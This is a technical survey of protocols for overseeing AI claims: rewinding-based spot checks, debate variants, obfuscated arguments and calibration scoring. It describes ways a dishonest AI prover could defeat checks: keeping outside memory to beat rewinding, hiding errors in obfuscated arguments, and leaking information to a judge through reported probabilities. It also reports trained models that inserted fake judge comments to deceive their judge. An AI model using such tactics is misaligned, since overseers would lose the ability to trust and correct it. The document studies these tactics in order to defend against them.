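Questions that depend on earlier answers are sorted into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. The system first proves that its recorded answers lead to the claimed result, then that the top-level questions follow from the answers below, and so on down to the documents. Each proof guarantees only that some list close to the recorded one is correct, so the system could switch between similar lists during the check.

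To prevent this, the system has to send a checksum of each level at the start. The simplest checksum records whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, which distinguishes any two lists that differ in exactly one place. Chen and colleagues use longer checksums that distinguish lists that differ in several places. The number of oracle queries grows with the number of levels.

Another of their protocols avoids this growth by using a hash function. The system sends a short fingerprint of its whole list of questions and answers, and proves that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result. The overseer then picks entries at random, the system reveals them, and the overseer puts those questions to the oracle. For a computation that tolerates 5% wrong answers, one run reveals 40 entries and catches a false result about 87% of the time. This protocol is secure only if the system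 can't find collisions in the hash function.

### Restoring the system to a saved state

The fingerprint stops the system from changing its list to suit the overseer's questions. A player can cheat this way in twenty questions by never picking an object and choosing each answer to fit the earlier ones. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) offers another safeguard for overseers who control the computer that runs the system. The overseer saves the system's state once its list is complete and restores that state before each question.

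Each question then goes to a system that has not seen the others, so its answers amount to a list fixed in advance. In twenty questions, one restored copy of the cheat might answer that the object is alive and another that it is made of steel. (The extractor for Schnorr's protocol also rewinds a prover, but to recover a secret.)

The check has three steps:

1. The system carries out the computation and records every question, answer and intermediate result. It encodes the record so that an error in one place affects many others.
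2. The system proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. This needs no oracle, because the answers are now ordinary data.
3. The overseer picks recorded questions at random, gets the system to read out each question with its answer, and puts the question to the oracle.

The costs depend on the length of the input (n), the length of the output (m), the number of steps in the computation (S) and the fraction of wrong answers it tolerates (ε). Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, they are:

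| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Overseer's preparation, once per procedure | n + m + S |
| Overseer's time per claim | n + m + 1/ε |
| Overseer's oracle queries per claim | 1/ε |
| System's time per claim | n + m + S + 1/ε |

The overseer's work per claim therefore hardly depends on how long the computation is. An honest system always passes, and a dishonest one has at most a one in three chance of passing each run. If ε is 5%, one run asks the oracle 36 questions. Five runs ask 180 questions and reduce the chance of accepting a false result to at most 1 in 243.

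The guarantee holds against provers with unlimited computing power and needs no cryptography. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage because AI is bringing more scrutiny to the assumptions behind cryptography. They cite two papers from October 2026, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's Claude, that claim to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long hard logical problems take to solve. Both results were still under review when Guan and colleagues wrote.

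The guarantee fails if the system has any memory outside the saved state. The system could keep track of the questions it has already answered by using a file of notes, a web page it can edit or another model it can message. An overseer should cut off outside connections before saving the state. This is possible even if the oracle is the web, because the system can finish its searches first.

### The digit-recognition experiment

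Guan and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small image classifier that is given only six pixels of a digit and identifies it correctly 59.4% of the time. The claim was that a majority of the classifier's guesses, each from a different random set of six pixels, agree on a particular digit. The number of guesses ranged from 256 to 2^26 (about 67 million).

The verifier needed about 76 oracle queries at every size and had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. About 30% of the guesses would have had to be wrong to change the outcome, so each query had a good chance of exposing a false claim. If the oracle were a person who took a minute per question, 76 questions would take a little over an hour and 67 million would take about 128 years.

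The savings in computing time were smaller. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as direct counting of all the guesses, but below roughly seven million guesses it was slower. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct counting on the larger tasks. These figures may understate how well the method would do in practice, because the researchers had stored the classifier's guesses beforehand, so each query was just a table lookup. But they also assumed that saving and restoring the prover took no time, which wouldn't be true for a large model.

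As Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could have estimated this majority without a prover by sampling about 76 guesses. The protocol is useful only when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the test did neither. The researchers also selected 50 images for which the majority was fairly clear. So the experiment gives a good idea of the resources the protocol needs but does not show that real oversight tasks are robust.

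### When checking a claim reveals the secret

Spot checks show the overseer some of the questions, and a question may contain the secret. A zero-knowledge check would avoid this, because it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. But Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (October 2026) that some claims have no such check, however long the overseer is willing to spend.

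One example is a company whose AI system has designed a drug molecule. A possible partner wants evidence that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests. But the molecule's structure is a trade secret, and anyone with a sample can analyse it to find the structure.

The proof uses a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. The claim is that some molecule passes every test, and the witness is that molecule. In this small version, the claim is false:

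| Molecule | Real results | Results that a cheat uses |
|---|---|---|
| A | pass, fail | pass, fail |
| B | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| C | fail, pass | pass, pass |
| D | pass, fail | pass, fail |

Suppose there were a protocol for proving such claims without revealing the molecule. A cheat could pick a molecule at random, say C, and run the honest prover's program with the results in the last column. The program would then send the same messages it would send if C had passed both tests.

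The partner must reject because C fails and the protocol is sound, but it would have to accept if C passed, because the protocol is complete. The messages and all other test results are the same in both cases, so the partner can tell them apart only by testing C.

The same must happen when the claim is true and C is the company's secret, so the partner has to find out what C is. With four molecules, it could test them all. In the theorem, the number of molecules doubles with each additional test, so there are 2^100 molecules for 100 tests. The partner can then know which one to test only if the company's messages reveal it.

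The argument rules out even a weaker kind of privacy, in which the partner may learn something about the molecule but not its full structure. It also applies to debate and, like the theorem of Barbara and colleagues, assumes that the test results are random and independent. Real chemistry is more predictable, so a private check may exist for a particular drug, but no method works for every claim of this kind.

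### Signed answers

The partner has to repeat a test to know that its result is genuine. Chiesa and colleagues remove this need by having the laboratory digitally sign each result together with the question it answers. The company then gives the partner a zero-knowledge proof that it holds signed results in which one molecule passes every test. Handing over the results themselves would reveal the molecule. The proof needs no oracle because an ordinary program can check the signatures.

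When an oracle signs its answers, every claim that depends on them has a fast zero-knowledge check. The method needs a collision-resistant hash function, but the computation doesn't have to be robust. For example, if a reviewer signs an approval for each of the contract's 1,000 passages, the system can prove that every passage has one. But the reviewer then has to read the whole contract, rather than only the passages the overseer picks for spot checks.

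The overseer also has to trust the signer. The laboratory must sign only genuine results and prevent anyone else from obtaining its signing key. It also sees the molecule, so keeping the secret depends on the laboratory. For a database or a model, Chiesa and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could do the signing.

Repeating a real test can also give a different result. If a bad molecule passes by chance 5% of the time, a company that runs the test 20 times and keeps only the best result has a 64% chance of getting a signed pass. The laboratory should therefore number its results, and the proof should cover all the tests on that molecule.

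### When the reviewers are wrong together

Spot checks and signatures show that the system reported the oracle's answers correctly, but not that the answers are true. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake can overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

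This doesn't work if the reviewers all make the same mistakes. Suppose 4% of the passages contain a phrase that misleads every lawyer trained in a certain country. Five such lawyers will all misjudge those passages. A system that has learned to predict their answers will make the same mistakes, so it will pass every spot check.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect such errors when AI systems do research that is hard to judge. Optimisation pressure concentrates a system's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. AI reviewers may not be much better at catching them, because models that share weights and training data may make the same errors.

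Plans for debate also assume that reviewers are reliable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists "good human input" as a condition, meaning that human answers reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions people actually have to judge. In a LessWrong post, Irving, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, describes systematic human error as a weak point of debate and summarises the requirement as "not too many errors in unknown places". If the overseer knows where reviewers are unreliable, it can at least send those questions to a different oracle.

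An overseer can check whether reviewers share errors by including questions with known answers. If two reviewers each get 10% of these wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on the same 6%, a second opinion adds little. But this test covers only questions that someone can already answer, and shared errors may be more common on the rest. If so, a laboratory measurement is worth more than another reviewer with the same training. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

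### Tasks that the overseer cannot describe

These methods all start from a procedure that the overseer can write down but doesn't have time to carry out. The procedure specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case in which the overseer can't describe the procedure. For example, when a system says that a photograph of an unmarked country road shows northern Portugal, there may be no known set of questions that would lead to that answer, and the overseer would then have nothing to spot-check.

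The overseer could ask the system to propose a procedure for checking the claim. If the claim is that a molecule is safe, the procedure might be to measure three properties and accept the molecule if all three fall within certain limits. A proof can show that the molecule passes, but the overseer still has to judge whether passing means that it is safe. A dishonest system could propose a procedure that its false claim would pass.

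As a safeguard, overseers can first test the procedure on cases that they pick and whose outcomes are known. Suppose it accepts all of 20 safe molecules but also 5 of 20 toxic ones. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a similar molecule is safe by only about four.

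## Using a second system to find the error in a claim

An overseer who doesn't know where to look for an error can ask a second AI system to find it. In a debate, one system (the prover) defends a claim and another (the critic) attacks it. A judge, usually a person or a weaker model, examines only the step they end up disagreeing on. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems this way in 2018. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, since the critic has to refute only one step of the liar's argument.

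*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prover that has written a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The prover traces the calculation, and the critic objects to one call to a software library. The prover cites the library's manual, and the critic replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can settle the dispute by checking the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

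### What debate guarantees in theory

Chomp shows how two systems can settle a claim that the judge can't check alone. Suppose the prover claims that row 5, column 36 is a winning opening on the 10 × 42 bar. The two systems play from that opening, with the critic moving second. If the claim is true and the prover plays perfectly, the critic has to eat the poisonous square. The judge only has to confirm that every move was legal.

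Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that an efficient judge can settle every problem in PSPACE with debates of this kind if both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real systems have limited computing power, so a critic that loses at Chomp may just have failed to find the winning reply.

In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, which works with debaters of limited power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes it in three steps:

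1. The prover writes out its whole computation, including a prediction of every answer it would need from the human judge.
2. The critic points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one human answer.

The honest side needs only slightly more computation than it takes to work out the answer, even if its opponent uses far more. The critic also greatly reduces the judge's work. Suppose an overseer wants to be certain whether the number of clear passages in a 1,000-passage contract is even. Without a critic, the reviewer would have to assess all 1,000. If the prover lists its prediction for each passage and a critic disputes the prediction for passage 612, the reviewer only has to read that passage.

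If the reviewer's answers vary from one occasion to the next, the judge has to sample the disputed step many times. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with its constants. The number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it exceeds 19 million even if a small change in the reviewer's probabilities changes the result by no more than the same amount. The judge also tolerates errors of up to 1/600 in the probabilities that the prover reports. Holland and colleagues show that a prover can use this tolerance to pass on information about an unrelated question, a little in each round, and still win the debate. So even when the verdict is correct, the prover may have influenced the judge on something else.

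A more basic limitation is that the prover has to write out its whole argument. A model may reach its answer through shortcuts learned from data, and the same argument in steps a person can judge may be far too long to write out. Recursive debate is meant to avoid this. The prover splits its claim into, say, 10 parts, the critic picks one, and the prover splits only that one. After six rounds they reach one of a million possible steps, although the prover has written only 60 statements. But the critic has to know in every round which part contains the error.

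### The experiments with human debaters

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests of recursive debate in which people played all the roles. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them. Another person, who did not see the debate, answered questions about what a problem meant.

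In each round, the debaters stated claims and could object to each other's, and the next round dealt with only one of the disputed claims. The researchers changed the rules as they found ways for debaters to cheat. For example, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. With AI systems, the opponent could question a copy of the system saved when it made the statement. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered instead.

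Even after all these repairs, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know there is an error but neither can find it. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

In one example, about a ball attached to a pole, the dishonest debater used a tree of subquestions whose answers together were supposed to establish the wrong answer. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false but could only spread the doubt across the tree. A commenter on the report pointed out that the honest debater's probabilities were the ones you would give if you knew only that the claim was false. At the early branches of such trees, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and the researchers saw no easy way to find it other than checking every node. They had not systematically tested whether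 other experts could do better.

Honest arguments looked much the same. They reached around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree written out. The largest disagreement about a final step was between about 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

### How to hide an error from everyone

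The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A critic can use Rabin's test to show that it is composite. A dishonest prover claims that it is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these two statements must be false, but a critic that could reliably tell which, for any X, could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat a debate, because the judge could see how different it looks from an honest proof. Their honest and dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell apart.

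They also give a general recipe in formal logic. Here is a slightly simplified version. Let F be a false statement, and let Y be a statement that nobody can settle. Call the statement "if Y, then F" P. The prover now defends F by claiming two things:

- P
- if P, then F

Together, the two claims imply F. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if Y is true, only P is false, and if Y is false, only the second claim is false. Nobody can tell which claim is false without knowing whether Y is true.

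The prover can split each of the two claims again in the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, and exactly one of them is false.

If a 100-step argument contains one false step, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. Suppose the judge checks 200 arguments of this length in this way, and 100 are sound while 100 contain one false step. The judge will catch about one of the false arguments, and about 99 will pass the check along with the 100 sound ones.

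### The cost of rejecting suspicious arguments

The judge could refuse to accept any argument that might be obfuscated. This restores soundness, because the judge accepts none of the 100 false arguments. But it gives up completeness, because the judge also rejects the 100 true claims, which their honest defenders can support only with a long argument.

Barnes and Christiano expect this loss to be large. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident because of long experience with similar problems, but have no argument that would make a layperson equally confident in a reasonable amount of time. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors.

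The judge can avoid some of this loss by finding out whether the critic would have located an error if there had been one. A mathematician who reads the proof behind a primality test can check each lemma, so the absence of an objection is evidence that the proof is sound, but failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 is very little evidence that it has none. An overseer can measure how reliably the critic finds errors by planting some in sound arguments of the same kind and counting how many it finds, as with a search for security holes. However, a dishonest prover will choose errors that the critic can't find, and these may be harder to find than the planted ones.

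*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a related test in which the critic challenges the prover to solve similar subproblems, each built around a solution the critic already knows. For example, the critic could multiply two large primes and ask whether the result has a prime factor below X. If the prover can't answer, its claim to know the answer for RSA-2048 isn't credible. According to the paper, this approach works in some cases but not others, since the critic can't always construct a similar problem with a known solution.

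### Betting against an estimate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced prover-estimator debate, which no longer requires the second system to find the error. Instead of attacking one part of the argument, this system, now called the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. In the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the original main theorem, the debate goes as follows:

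1. The prover states whether a claim is true. The estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few parts that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how likely they are to be false in combination.
4. The prover picks one part and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. That part becomes the new claim, and the prover splits it in turn. The bet pays out if the estimator's probabilities for the smaller parts contradict its earlier estimate in the direction that the prover predicted.
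6. In the last round, the human judge's answer settles the bet.

The prover gains the difference between the estimate and the outcome if it bets in the right direction, and loses that amount if it bets in the wrong one. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Later bets count for more than earlier ones, so a system that has lied for several rounds can't keep its gains once the truth is known.

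In a single round on the false 100-step argument, the estimator knows that the conclusion is false but not where the error is. It therefore declares that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one, which gives every step a 99% probability of being true. The prover, which doesn't know where the error is either, picks a step and bets that 99% is too low. It wins 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so on average it wins nothing. Betting that 99% is too high also averages zero. To profit, the prover would have to know more than the estimator about where the error is.

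The general proof depends on indistinguishability, which means the estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth. It doesn't have to identify which parts are true. If the prover could find a pattern in the estimator's mistakes, the estimator could use a copy of the prover to find the same pattern and correct for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a limited number of these corrections leaves the prover with almost no advantage.

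The proof has two practical limitations. First, the estimator's computation can grow in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so a 100-step argument has to be split in stages. Second, the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its construction can't be followed directly because each correction uses the true answers, so training has to find such an estimator some other way.

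### Arguments that survive small errors

Prover-estimator debate has a problem when the prover is honest. Suppose all 100 steps are true, and a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities as before. The prover knows every step is true, so it bets that one of the estimates is too low and wins 0.01. But a bluffing prover also wins 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100, so the two cases are almost as hard to tell apart as in the human experiments.

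The prover can win much more when an argument rests on many pieces of evidence. Suppose the claim is that most of the 90 studies of a drug found it effective, and the prover says that 60 of them did. At least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so an estimator that rates the claim false must assign at least one of them a 25% or higher chance of being wrong. If the studies are sound, the prover can bet on that one and win at least 0.25, which is 25 times as much as in the 100-step argument.

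Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each part have at most a ρ × ε probability of changing the answer to the main claim. ρ is 4 for the drug studies and 100 for an argument that needs all of its 100 steps. An honest prover can count on a reward only if it finds a stable split and knows the answers to all the parts, while a dishonest one does badly whether or not the split is stable. So when no stable argument exists, the protocol tends to reject the claim, even if both systems know it is true.

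*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later turned this into a simpler rule. The critic first calculates the sensitivity of the prover's argument, and the prover loses immediately if it is too high. Otherwise, the critic picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure. In the drug example, it picks one of the 60 favourable studies. If the prover is lying, at least 15 of them don't support the claim, so the critic has at least a 25% chance of picking one of those. If the prover had claimed a bare majority of 50 out of 99, a single false study could change the result, and the chance of picking it could be as low as 2%.

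If each study's result rests on a similar two-thirds majority, and so on for three levels, one debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 64. Then 191 debates are enough to catch it with 95% confidence, even though the full argument ends in 729,000 questions. Unlike the estimator, this critic doesn't have to learn anything about the prover's strategy. The guarantee also holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average over many questions.

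Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as an oracle. For an argument that needs all of its 100 steps, the critic and the judge together have to query the oracle about at least 90 of them to be right 95% of the time. To avoid this limit, the critic must know something about the steps that it didn't learn from the oracle.

An overseer can therefore ask the prover for a different kind of argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that, under the original definition of stability, a claim has a stable argument whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support it. The overseer then needs some reason to believe the evidence is independent. The opinions of five lawyers with the same training, for example, are not. Mathematical proofs usually can't take this form, because one wrong step can invalidate the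 whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

### Which of the original examples remain unsolved

Elizabeth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020, praised the mathematics of prover-estimator debate in the forum discussion of the 2025 post, but wrote that it doesn't solve the examples in her original report. She had always regarded obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge could get soundness by ignoring suspicious arguments, and the open question was how to accept the honest ones. As she read the stability condition, it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be right.

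Irving agreed with Barnes that the result should not much change how serious anyone thinks the problem is. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments, so the physics problems, including the ball attached to a pole, remain unsolved unless someone finds stable arguments for them. Barnes thought this might be possible, because the honest debaters in her experiments could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

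She also hoped for a protocol that could determine whether the debaters would have found an error if there were one. Such a protocol would accept a long proof that a primality test works, because the debaters understand its lemmas, but would reject a list of intervals that supposedly contain no factors. Prover-estimator debate doesn't make this distinction.

Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the error is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have access to the same knowledge, as two copies of one model would. A stronger or very different prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against. An overseer who uses a trusted but weaker model as the second system loses this part of the guarantee.

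### Experiments with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long reading passages and stronger models in place of the human judge. Training didn't work. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the provers' average rewards remained negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability of about 50%. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

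Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training. The models' small size, the shallow debates and the unreliable rewards could also explain much of it. They didn't measure obfuscation and don't think the result refutes the theory.

A simpler form of debate has worked better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. In one version the judge saw only the solution, and in the other it also saw a critique by a second copy of the model. This second copy received more reward the less the judge believed the solution.

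| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critique closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak later in training when the model was trained with a critic. Without one, the model learned to deceive the judge, and its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. A growing share of its solutions contained fake comments from the judge or the critic, reaching about 90% by the time training was 30% complete.

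The critic learned to deceive as well. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a post about the experiment that even then the critic used bold type and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. They compare it to a lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts. They can tolerate this because they use debate only for training and keep only the model that writes the solutions. An overseer who uses the critique to judge a particular claim can't tolerate it as easily. The word limit is also a drawback, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

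In an additional test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. When they instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts changed too little or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from. Whatever the reason, a critic can recognise a wrong solution and still fail to persuade the judge.

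The judge's ability matters in other settings too. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for its answer, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate was better only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. The pairs that met this condition included Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro.

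None of these experiments shows how often language models can hide an error from each other. In the mathematics experiment, for example, the debate usually ended after one critique, and the researchers measured only whether the final answer was right. In the 2025 discussion, Irving said that the experiments since 2020 had lacked the power to detect the problem, and that his team hoped to build datasets to reveal it. Barnes recommended well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She would count a protocol as a success only if it reached the right answer very reliably, not if it merely beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

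## Scoring stated confidence against claims that are later settled

When an overseer can't test a claim directly, the system can still say how confident it is. One statement such as "I'm 90% sure this road is in northern Portugal" proves little, but an overseer can collect many such statements and compare them with the correct answers once they are known.

### Calibrated and informative

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims turn out true. About 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true.

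A system can be calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions. For example, a system that calls every random number near 2^250 composite, with 99.4% confidence, is calibrated even though it hasn't examined any of the numbers. Similarly, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a language model can be calibrated, under their definition, by giving every possible text the same probability.

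Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first states 70% confidence every time. The second states 90% for 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 are right. Both are calibrated, but only the second system's stated confidence helps an overseer decide which answers to use.

Researchers often report two measures, calibration error and AUROC. To calculate calibration error, they sort answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps. This error is zero for both systems. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the first system, the same as if its confidence levels were random, and 0.79 for the second.

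### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, combines both qualities in one number. The penalty for a claim is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false.

Suppose a system has 0.7 confidence in a claim. If it reports 0.7, its penalty is 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 1.0, its penalty is 0 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, which averages 0.30.

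In general, a system with belief p that reports q expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The reported confidence q affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a system does best on average by reporting its real belief. The other term, p(1 − p), shrinks as beliefs approach 0 or 1, so the score also favours informative systems. The two systems above have average penalties of 0.21 and 0.15.

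Some reasonable-looking scores aren't proper. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the average penalty would be 0.42 for the honest report of 0.7 and only 0.30 for the false report of 1.0.

The Brier score penalizes exaggerated confidence too lightly near certainty. A system that believes a claim with probability 99% but reports 99.9% is penalized only 0.000081 on average. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, penalizes the same exaggeration by 0.014 on average. It has no upper limit, so a single false claim made with 100% confidence receives an infinite penalty.

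Proper scoring also works only if the system gains nothing else from its report. If an overseer acts on every claim stated at 90% confidence or more, and the system gets an extra 0.05 each time, a system that is 75% confident does better by reporting 90%. The exaggeration worsens its expected score by only 0.0225.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models don't require a stated confidence. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks work this way. They argue this is one reason models keep making up plausible falsehoods. When they asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three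 attempts.

The effect is large in the earlier example, where a system faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions, has good grounds for 100 of its answers and can only guess the other 900. It scores 95 points if it answers only the 100, and 545 on average if it also guesses the rest.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, an error costs 9 points. A system that is 95% sure then expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering, and one that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. At exactly 90% it makes no difference. (For a threshold of 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

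Under this rule, the system in the example has an expected score of 50 points from answering the 100 questions and would lose 3,600 by guessing on the other 900. The overseer doesn't need the system to state any probabilities. Running the same test at several thresholds shows whether it stops answering at the right point, a property Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

They also want the rule built into the mainstream benchmarks rather than into extra tests for made-up answers. Developers compete on the mainstream ones, where a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

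### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can also use such a score in training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give an answer and a confidence. Its reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. An honest model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so it should choose the answer most likely to be right and state its real confidence.

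The first part of the reward is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score would bring this problem back. A model with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 it would get for a deliberate error.

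The reward that Damani and colleagues use is closely related to the threshold rule. If the points in that rule are multiplied by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If the threshold t is then drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a system that answers whenever its confidence exceeds t has an expected score of exactly half that reward.

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and compared their method with training on right-or-wrong rewards. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often had reason to be unsure.

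| Test | Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | With confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | With confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Six unfamiliar datasets (after HotpotQA) | Right or wrong | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar datasets (after HotpotQA) | With confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

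On HotpotQA, the trained model had mostly learned how often it was right overall, and only to a limited extent which of its answers were right. Its calibration error was only 0.03, but a model with the same accuracy that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would have a calibration error of about zero. That model's average Brier penalty would be 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model.

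On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. When the researchers sampled several answers to one of these questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

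Three 2026 papers build on this method. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* uses it as a starting point for training models to reason about a distribution of answers. *RL-ARC* keeps the Brier score but also uses the confidence the model states while reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* works out which rewards encourage both accuracy and honest confidence when the model gives a single answer. It also notes that two other rewards proposed in 2026 aren't proper, so they don't necessarily encourage calibration. One uses the plain difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy.

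Damani and colleagues' reward requires the right answer to every training question. Claims that may never be settled need other rewards.

### What a track record can support

If an overseer checks 300 of a system's claims and finds no error, the error rate is probably below 1%. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct claims in a row would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the overseer can rule out a higher rate with about 95% confidence. In general, n checks without an error put the error rate below about 3/n, with the same confidence.

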